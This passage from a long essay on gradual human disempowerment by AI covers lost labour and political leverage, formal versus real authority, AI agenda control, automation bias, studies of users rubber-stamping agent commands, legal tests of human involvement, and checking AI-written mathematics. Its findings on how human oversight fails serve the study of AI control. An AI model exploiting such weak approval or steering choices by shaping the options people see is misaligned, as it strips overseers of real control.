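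Workers can also lose leverage while labour's share is still high. Suppose labour earns 60% of output as before, but AI systems could take over the strikers' jobs immediately for 10% more than their wages. Employers would then lose only the extra cost, a tenth of the 18% of output that strikers earn, or 1.8% of output. By Emerson's reasoning, workers' power depends on how easily employers could manage without them, and labour's share of income may take years to reflect that.

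Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order to shoot. If AI firms pay most of the tax and machines do most of the policing, a government could roll back people's rights with less harm to itself. It could also detect and stop a revolt before it became a threat.

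Ideas, customs and stories have needed human minds to spread, which has limited how harmful they can be. An ideology that destroys the communities that hold it eventually runs out of believers. AI systems that write, choose and pass on cultural material could keep such an ideology going without many believers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

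The cultural part of the argument seems the weakest of the three. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating enough to post about. People in the dependent civilisation still read, watch and listen, so anything made for them has to appeal to them. The need for human audiences may therefore decline much more slowly than the need for human workers, although something can appeal to people and still be bad for them.

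Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work in either direction, so a healthy institution will not necessarily correct an unhealthy one. Governments regulate markets, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A firm that gains from replacing people can likewise spend part of the gain on lobbying for rules that make replacing them easier.

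Even a successful correction can move the problem somewhere else. If wages disappear, a government can tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would shift economic leverage from citizens to the state.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, explains why losing several kinds of leverage together is worse than losing one. In the past, people who lost out in one area could usually push back in another. When the rich captured the government, for example, the poor could still threaten unrest. AI could weaken people's economic, political, military and ideological leverage at the same time. The draft adds that institutions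 would come to depend instead on the companies and states that control the most advanced AI, giving them more influence.

### What oil money does to governments

The weakest assumption in this reasoning is that institutions treat people worse when they need them less. An incentive to serve people can weaken without the service getting worse, since habit, law and ordinary decency also affect what officials do. A partial test comes from what political scientists call *rentier states*, whose governments get much of their money from selling natural resources such as oil and so need less from taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as an existing example of governments that have become more independent of their citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues go further and say that such states consistently show weaker democratic accountability.

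The research is more divided than that. Michael Ross (2001), whom they cite, found across many countries and several decades that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. He suggested, among other explanations, that oil lets governments tax people lightly, buy support and pay for repression.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because countries with oil may be undemocratic for unrelated historical reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore used much longer historical records to compare countries with their own past. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from resources grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the long records combine two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries,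 but governments then took over the industry. Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil made authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil affects politics mainly when the government itself gets the money, so how a government taxes AI firms would matter. A government that lives on taxes from a few AI companies resembles an oil state more closely than one whose citizens own the companies and pay tax on the dividends. The finding is also about the survival of dictatorships, so it is weaker evidence that an established democracy would decay once it had another source of money.

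Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and gas without losing its democracy, which is still one of the most stable in the world. The obvious explanation is that it was a democracy long before it found oil, so voters and parliament could decide what to do with the money. Present-day democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before AI did most of the work. But the Norwegian government still needs its citizens to pay high taxes, staff the hospitals and serve in the army, so Norway doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state hardly needs people.

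The same limitation applies to the dictatorships. Oil revenue can replace taxes but not police or soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states share their wealth with elites and the army to keep them loyal. A government with automated police and soldiers might not have to. The evidence from oil therefore supports the modest claim that non-tax income can help an unaccountable government stay unaccountable. The larger claim, that a democratic government would stop serving people once it no longer needed them, is mostly an inference from incentives.

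### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection. He accepts that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe ways the process could speed itself up, but argues that they leave out what could slow, redirect or reverse it. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

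Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or relationships depend on it, and others to organise against it because they have lost income or autonomy to it.

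He also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. A process that runs smoothly in one of these places might stall in another. The "social singularity" of his title is a sudden social change that happens because people expect advanced AI, and it may come before the technology itself. On this view, a widely believed warning about disempowerment could help prevent it.

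Jedlička offers his historical cases as guides to what might happen, not as a predictive model. He concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it targeted. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

His critique is convincing as a warning against treating the outcome as automatic. It does less damage to the claim that people lose leverage as others stop needing them, because many of his examples of resistance depend on that leverage. Screenwriters can delay production while studios need their scripts, but a strike ten years after studios stopped using human writers would not delay anything. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, when people still have something to withhold, but at that stage they have less reason to resist because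 the losses are small and the products are cheap and pleasant. Much depends on whether people become alarmed before they become replaceable, and neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues can tell us whether they will.

Competition between countries also makes resistance harder. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the countries with the most disempowered populations may end up with the most powerful economies. Jedlička's point about different national paths helps only if the countries that choose a slower path can withstand pressure from those that don't.

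### Votes, shares and laws

People in the dependent civilisation have already lost most of the leverage that comes from work. They still have votes, legal ownership and a legal veto, none of which obviously depends on being useful. A surgeon's vote counts the same as the vote of someone who has never had a job. Retired people do little paid work, but they can keep a good deal of influence, and politicians still compete for their support.

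Retired people, however, live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and under governments that still need those workers. If everyone were in effect retired, they would have no such allies. Their votes would matter only if somebody carried out the results, even when the losers preferred to ignore them.

Emerson's account of authority helps to explain this. He describes a dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time, because the rest of the faculty would back the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. The dean's authority extends as far as the group that would support it. Elections work similarly: a defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers would stop cooperating with one who stayed. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, the result of an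 election depends largely on whether those systems would enforce it. (If they reliably would, because they are aligned with what people want, votes might be more secure than they are now.)

Ownership looks more promising, because owners receive the income that labour loses. If labour's share of output falls to 5%, the other 95% goes to the owners of land, firms and AI systems, all of whom are people in the dependent civilisation. Widespread ownership would solve the problem of income without making people depend on government payments.

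Owning shares is a poor substitute for being able to strike, though. Workers who strike take their labour out of production, but a shareholder who sells in protest only transfers her shares to a buyer, and the machines keep running. To change what a company does, owners have to act together through boards and votes, so they face the same question of whether anyone will carry out their decision. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They kept much of their land, but the new wealth came from factories that other people built.

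Laws could protect people more directly by making people necessary again. A government can require a human doctor to approve each new drug, or a human officer to authorise each use of force. Doctors and officers can then withhold their approval, even if AI systems could do the job without them. Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, for example by paying a doctor to approve whatever the AI system recommends.

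A need that exists only in law is also easier to remove than one that comes from the work itself. A government cannot end a hospital's need for nurses by passing a bill if nobody else can do the nursing. It can quickly repeal a requirement for a doctor's signature, and doctors could not stop the repeal by refusing to work, because the hospitals would run without them. Constitutional protection would make the rule harder to repeal, but courts would still have to apply the constitution and somebody would have to enforce their judgments. In the dependent civilisation, AI systems do most of that work as well.

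## Who decides when the adviser knows more

A law that requires a doctor's signature on every new drug lets doctors block a drug, but it doesn't ensure that their judgment decides which drugs are approved. A doctor who can't tell a good application from a bad one will usually sign what the experts recommend. Although she keeps the right to decide, the experts then determine which drugs patients get, and they don't have to disobey her or lie to her to do it.

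### The master and the officials

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing an expert. He thought this was true of kings, presidents and parliaments, and even of a whole people with the power to hold referendums and remove officials. Frederick the Great was an absolute monarch, but when he issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials dismissed them as an amateur's passing ideas and ignored them.

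Weber thought absolute monarchs were in one way weaker than constitutional ones, because officials were their only source of information. A constitutional king could also listen to public criticism of the administration. Officials kept secrets to protect their advantage, and they preferred a parliament that knew little. Rulers responded by setting up councils in which experts kept one another in check, so that the ruler could use their knowledge without giving up control to them. The dependent civilisation could try something similar with AI advisers from competing developers.

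Weber thought that officials had power because they knew things their master needed to know to overrule them. Being indispensable would not have given them power alone, since slaves were just as indispensable in economies that ran on their labour and had very little power.

Frederick's officials refused to carry out his orders, but the dependent civilisation's AI systems follow the orders they are given, as far as anyone can tell. Even an obedient expert can end up making the decisions, though, and two economists use a simple model to explain why.

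### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them. The directors may approve whatever the top executives propose, and the executives often approve whatever each division proposes.

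The model has a boss, called the principal, and a subordinate, called the agent. They can carry out one of several projects or do nothing, which is worth zero to both. Some projects would be very bad for them, and they can't tell the projects apart without studying them. In the simplest version, only two are worth considering. One of these gives the principal a benefit $B$ and the other gives her nothing. One also gives the agent a private benefit, such as an easier job or better career prospects, and the other gives him nothing. The probability that they prefer the same project is $a$.

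Both of them study the projects. The principal learns everything about them with probability $E$ and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability $e$. One of three things then happens:

1. If the principal is informed, she chooses her favourite project, whatever the agent recommends.
2. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite project and she accepts it.
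3. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

In the second case, the principal could refuse, but she has no reason to. Refusing would get her nothing, and choosing some other project blindly might be disastrous, whereas the agent's project gives her $B$ with probability $a$. The agent therefore has real authority in these cases, which occur with probability

$$(1-E)e$$

The principal's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own study, is

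$$B\,[E + (1-E)ea]$$

Suppose the principal is the board of doctors in the dependent civilisation and the agent is the AI systems. The board understands 5% of the applications ($E = 0.05$) and the AI systems understand 99% ($e = 0.99$). The AI systems then have real authority over $0.95 \times 0.99$, or about 94%, of cases. The table shows what the board can expect, depending on how often the AI systems' choice suits the board. For comparison, it also shows a better-informed board and a board without AI advisers.

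| | Cases the AI systems decide | Board's benefit if $a = 0.95$ | Board's benefit if $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board understands 5% | 94% | 0.94$B$ | 0.52$B$ |
| Board understands 50% | 50% | 0.97$B$ | 0.75$B$ |
| Board understands 5% and has no AI systems | 0% | 0.05$B$ | 0.05$B$ |

A board that understands 5% of the applications has the same legal power and makes the same small share of the decisions whether $a$ is 0.95 or 0.5. It gets almost everything it wants in the first case and about half in the second. A board can therefore get most of what it wants by depending on its adviser, even if it never uses its veto.

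The board does better with the AI systems even when they suit it only half the time, since 0.52$B$ is about ten times what it could get without them. A society might sensibly keep an adviser that serves it badly, because doing without one would be worse. An AI system could have a low $a$ without any selfish motive. For example, it might choose the drugs that do best on the outcome it was told to measure, such as blood pressure, when patients care more about how they feel.

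The table also shows how trust can reduce people's reasons to stay informed. If the board trains enough doctors to understand 50% of applications, it gains 0.03$B$ when $a$ is 0.95, but 0.23$B$ when $a$ is 0.5. Aghion and Tirole derive the general result that a principal supervises less when the agent's interests are closer to hers and when he puts more effort into learning. A board that believes its AI systems are well informed and well aligned would see little point in paying for training, but if it is wrong about the alignment, it loses almost half of what it could have had.

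The principal knows $a$ in the model, but a real board would have to estimate it, and the few applications it understands would help. If the board understands 50 applications out of 1,000, it can expect to disagree with the AI systems about two or three of them when $a$ is 0.95, and about 25 when $a$ is 0.5. The board can therefore learn a lot about $a$ from a few applications, as long as the AI systems choose the same way whether or not the board understands the case.

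The board can still keep any drug off the market, but a veto gives people very little power to choose between proposals if they can't tell good ones from bad.

Aghion and Tirole describe an exception in a footnote, where the agent can sometimes give the principal verifiable facts about a project. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the projects that would harm her, even though she can't rank the rest. The doctors could similarly refuse every application that didn't include trial results on deaths and serious side effects. They could do this without understanding the chemistry, as long as they could trust the trial results.

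Real authority also depends on time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift it towards subordinates. They mention directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report and then usually have to approve it. The operator of the dependent civilisation's power grid may have a few seconds to judge an emergency plan, so $E$ is close to zero there however well trained the operator is. Elected members have the same kind of legal right over the budget, but they spend weeks on it and so probably have more real authority over it.

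In the model, close supervision gives a subordinate less reason to study the projects, because he expects his boss to overrule him. The boss may therefore do better by giving up some control. This applies to people who work alongside AI systems, but it isn't obvious that it applies to the systems themselves, which may not need a private benefit to motivate them.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a principal who can let either a human agent or an AI system decide. The AI system's choices may be closer to what she wants, but the human will put less effort into learning about the options if he expects the AI system to decide. They find that a principal who wants that effort is more likely to give the human authority, and also to invest less in making the AI reliable or to adopt one that may be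 biased.

This gives an employer a selfish reason to leave people in charge, but only while their effort is useful to it. In the dependent civilisation, AI systems learn almost everything that people could learn and much more. A health service that still wanted doctors who could recognise a bad drug would probably have to let them make real decisions, and patients would suffer when some of those decisions turned out worse than the AI systems' choices.

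### Choosing from somebody else's list

An uninformed principal in the model receives a single recommendation, whereas the regional assembly can choose among three bridges. That choice may give the assembly less power than it seems to, because AI systems drew up the list. Whoever draws up a list has *agenda control*, meaning power over which options reach the person who chooses.

The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and a colleague have mathematically modelled three ways that AI could erode people's ability to make decisions together. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three. The AI doesn't vote or overrule anyone, but it controls which options people consider. People don't know about the options it leaves out, so they have no reason to object.

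Suppose a ferry would have cost a tenth as much as any of the bridges. The AI systems dropped it early because it would be slower, and the assembly never heard about it. Many members would have preferred a ferry and lower taxes. They can still reject all three bridges, but this doesn't help them much if they think the alternative is no crossing at all. A right to ask for new options would help more, but only if somebody thought of a ferry.

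Agenda control can decide an outcome even when nobody leaves anything out. Suppose that the assembly has 99 members in three equal groups, which rank an arch bridge, a cable bridge and a tunnel as follows:

| Group of 33 members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Arch | Cable | Tunnel |
| Second | Cable | Tunnel | Arch |
| Third | Tunnel | Arch | Cable |

The assembly votes on two of the designs, and then on the winner against the third. The arch would beat the cable bridge by 66 votes to 33, the cable bridge would beat the tunnel by the same margin, and the tunnel would beat the arch. If the first vote is between the arch and the cable bridge, the arch wins it and then loses to the tunnel. If the first vote is between the cable bridge and the tunnel, the arch wins the final vote. If the first vote is between the tunnel and the arch, the cable bridge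 wins the final vote.

The AI system that schedules the votes can therefore choose the winner, as long as members vote for the design they prefer. It can do this without hiding a design or giving anyone false information. It may also do it unintentionally, since the votes have to take place in some order. Human committee chairs have the same power now. The order stops mattering if a majority prefers one design to each of the others, because that design wins every vote it is in. So this kind of agenda control depends on how members are divided, whereas leaving options out can also work on a united assembly.

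People already choose from lists that AI systems write. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million completed turns in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and used Claude to classify why it had stopped each time. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches that Claude had proposed. Software developers can often think of another approach and type it in, which makes them less vulnerable than the assembly. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

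### How carefully people approve

Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed principal always overrules a recommendation that doesn't suit her. Experiments suggest that people often don't, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a well-known 2023 experiment that predates today's AI systems. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to win the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

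These figures show that people can defer to a machine about something they are able to judge. The very experienced radiologists usually rated a mammogram correctly, so they were the informed principals of the model, but a wrong suggestion still led many of them to a wrong rating. The figures don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes with real products, because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made many of them wrong on purpose.

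Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. According to the review, having the AI explain its reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

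People often don't defer to algorithms, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. It also describes one study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations. Judges who override an algorithm have real authority, but they don't always use it well. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out relevant information. The review also discusses evidence that some departures from algorithmic advice reflect racial bias.

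A judge typically reads a file, sees the defendant and has a reason to form an opinion before looking at a score. Supervising *AI agents*, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running commands or sending messages, is more monotonous. Supervisors may get dozens or hundreds of requests for permission in a day, and most are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. As with the board that approved 4,000 applications, we can learn little from the approval rate alone about how carefully users read the requests. The company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session,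 but about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. According to Anthropic's data on how the two sets of results overlap, the human reviewers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943, so adding human approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

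Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and it had a commercial interest in users interrupting its agents less. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that approving everything an agent does gives people control over it.

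Other researchers have found similar problems by asking people about their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Knowing about the risk didn't seem to help. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. (The survey can't show why. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more problems and have more requests to approve.)

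Requests for approval are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what people want, since they may approve only because they are tired.

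People who can't pay attention to hundreds of decisions could instead make a few rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

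The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than the people who judged every action and about 14 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until the agent was already at work. The users personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

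The result comes only from a simulation, and some users may have been happy with an extra action when they saw it. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people could control AI systems by setting general rules and leaving the details to machines. Writing a rule that settles future cases is hard, and people are tempted to keep the option of deciding later, even if they will then decide carelessly.

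Keeping the final say may also make people more willing to rely on an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants set prices in a market. Both participants used a pricing algorithm in 62% to 72% of markets when it gave recommendations, but in only around a quarter, after the first round, when they had to hand the decision over to it. Participants could ignore the recommendations, so this doesn't show that they lost control. It suggests that a veto could speed up delegation by making people feel safer about it, even if they rarely use the veto.

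Some of Anthropic's own data is more encouraging for human control. When Claude Code presents a plan rather than a request to run one command, users reject it 39% of the time. Users know what they want the software to do, and a plan is closer to that than a command is. In the model's terms, $E$ is much higher for plans than for commands, which is consistent with how often users reject plans.

Experienced users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns rather than 5%. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement like this as contingent delegation. The agent can act without permission, and the principal steps in afterwards if reversing the decision would do less harm than letting it stand. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters,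 but not approving every action.

This seems right as a description of good supervision, and most managers supervise skilled employees in a similar way. But an interruption isn't always a sign of control. Users interrupted Claude to supply missing context or correct it in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's service for other software companies, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. A civilisation whose people rejected four plans in ten but didn't check the commands might still be running its affairs. If they also stopped understanding the plans, approving them would be no better than approving the commands.

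### Legal tests of human involvement

Lawmakers have faced a version of this problem for years, because a rule against automated decisions is easy to evade if any click by a person makes the decision count as human. Suppose a bank's AI system assesses loan applications and a clerk confirms 300 refusals a day. Whether these refusals count as automated depends on the legal test.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The article clearly applies if the bank has no clerk, but a bank with a clerk could argue that a person made the decision. European data protection regulators have tried to close this gap by stating in their guidance that a token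 gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for each person and left the lending decision to banks. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, because the bank had formal authority over the loan but the court was willing to consider who really made the decision.

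The SCHUFA test would apply to the clerk who refuses everyone with a low score. It is harder to apply when the clerk considers several factors and the score matters a lot but not always. An applicant may also struggle to prove how much weight the bank gave the score, because the evidence is in the bank's records of other people's applications.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk who confirms a refusal every minute would probably not count as meaningfully involved. But the Act also permits solely automated decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR does, provided that people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It may therefore treat more decisions that are human in name only as automated, while still allowing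 many of them. Its protection depends on applicants complaining and on someone being able to review their complaints properly.

These laws protect individuals from decisions about them, so they would not cover much of the consequential thinking in the dependent civilisation, such as designing a bridge, planning for a grid emergency or setting a national budget. An AI system could leave the ferry off the assembly's list without breaking any of these laws.

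The EU's AI Act is broader, because it applies to the design of AI systems in areas it treats as high-risk, including parts of the management of electricity supply. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

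Article 14 would address a control room whose override doesn't work or whose screens don't show the operator enough to judge what the system is doing. It would help less with an operator who has the right information and a working switch but never recognises a reason to use it. Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to remove it, given how the developers who knew most about security problems behaved.

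For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The figures from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of how much a second reviewer might add. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches a given request is

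$$1 - (1 - 0.136)^2 \approx 0.25$$

About three-quarters would still get through. People might be much better at checking a face, which is a different task, but two careless approvals are still a weak safeguard.

California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions is easier to understand than any of these tests. It bars employers from letting software dismiss a worker before any person has looked at the case. But its effect depends on what that person has to do. If a manager's agreement is enough, an employer could comply by having one manager confirm every dismissal the software recommends, and the workers would be in much the same position as the bank's applicants.

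A regulator could test human involvement more directly, as Anthropic's vendor did, by mixing some false recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers rejected. This test would expose the clerk who confirms everything, and would be hard to pass by hiring someone just to click. It would work only where somebody already knew which recommendations were false.

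## Checking work that people could not have done

People can often check an answer they could never have found. In the dependent civilisation, nobody could have designed the bridge or discovered the drug, but people might still be able to tell whether a recommendation was sound. If most science and design were like this, people might stay in control by testing what AI systems produce and rejecting whatever fails, without doing any of the science or design themselves.

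### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The 24th prime is 89, and it works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication:

$$89 \times 97 = 8{,}633$$

A child who can multiply can check proposed factors of a number without knowing how anyone found them or trusting whoever did. The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. If both factors are primes several hundred digits long, no publicly known method would find them in a lifetime on existing computers, but a cheap laptop can multiply them almost instantly.

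This doesn't work for every claim, even in arithmetic. Suppose an AI system correctly reports that 8,629 has no such factors. No single multiplication can confirm this, and the obvious check is to try all 24 primes again. Mathematicians have faster methods for large numbers, but these are harder to follow. Similarly, a few healthy patients can't establish that a drug is harmless, even though one patient injured by it would refute the claim.

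Policies with distant effects are much harder to check. Suppose AI systems propose a new way of teaching children to read, and predict that those children will be richer and healthier at 40. People would have to wait more than 30 years to find out. If people adopt one such policy a year, 30 will be in force before anyone knows whether the first one worked. Even then, people would have to work out how the same children would have turned out under the old method. They could run a trial and test the children's reading at seven, but they would then be relying on another prediction, that children who read better at seven will be healthier at 40.

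Most consequential thinking falls somewhere between the factors and the reading policy in how well people can check it. For example, engineers can drive loaded lorries onto a bridge before it opens, but they can't wait 80 years to see how it corrodes.

### The October 2026 mathematics release

People should be able to control AI by checking its work more easily in mathematics than in almost any other field, because nobody has to wait decades to see whether a proof is valid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the published results into 372 families. Most results took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power.

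Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A person or an AI system writes out the proof as formal steps, and a small core program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People who trust the core program don't have to trust the author. OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, and the model that found those proofs also translated them into Lean, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Lean's core program still checks the model's proofs.

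The core program can't check whether the formal statement means what its author claims in English. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, because no number is both, so there are no exceptions. The proof would be valid but useless, and someone could misread it as a result about ordinary numbers. A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

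A mathematician may want to be sure that a statement is proved, to understand why it is true, and to control which questions anyone works on. Each of these is possible without the others.

About 42% of the main results in this release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, and says that its own audit found the problems. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the real share with errors could be much higher, since hardly anyone had had time to check the results.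 Lean would reject an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so errors like this are most likely to survive in results without a Lean version.

Experts can check the remaining proofs, but slowly. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. If the 42% figure applies to the 372 families, about 216 have no Lean proof of their main result. One specialist spending two weeks on each would need more than eight years. Even when checking an answer is easier than finding it, people can fall behind if AI systems find answers fast enough.

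Understanding is a separate problem, because Lean can accept a proof that no human can follow. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in The Conversation, whose author described a senior colleague's attempt to read one of the manuscripts. The colleague had long been interested in the problem, but found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer. The proof may still be correct. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that working through a hard problem can produce new techniques and reveal connections between fields. Mathematicians who receive a correct but unreadable proof miss some of these benefits.

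People who know a field can also find faults that don't affect a result's validity and that a Lean proof would not expose. According to Scientific American, experts who read a paper of nearly 250 pages after the August release concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade.

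People chose the questions the model worked on in October, but they were OpenAI's staff. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company also decided which results were significant enough to publish, and it did not release the prompts. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

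In principle, mathematicians could still decide which questions to pursue even if they never proved another theorem. They would pose the questions, AI systems would write the proofs and Lean would check them. The mathematicians would be like the woman who can't dress without help but directs her assistant. However, good questions often come from understanding earlier answers, so mathematicians who can't see why recent theorems are true may struggle to think of worthwhile new questions and end up picking from a list that an AI system wrote.

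### One engineer and half a million lines of code

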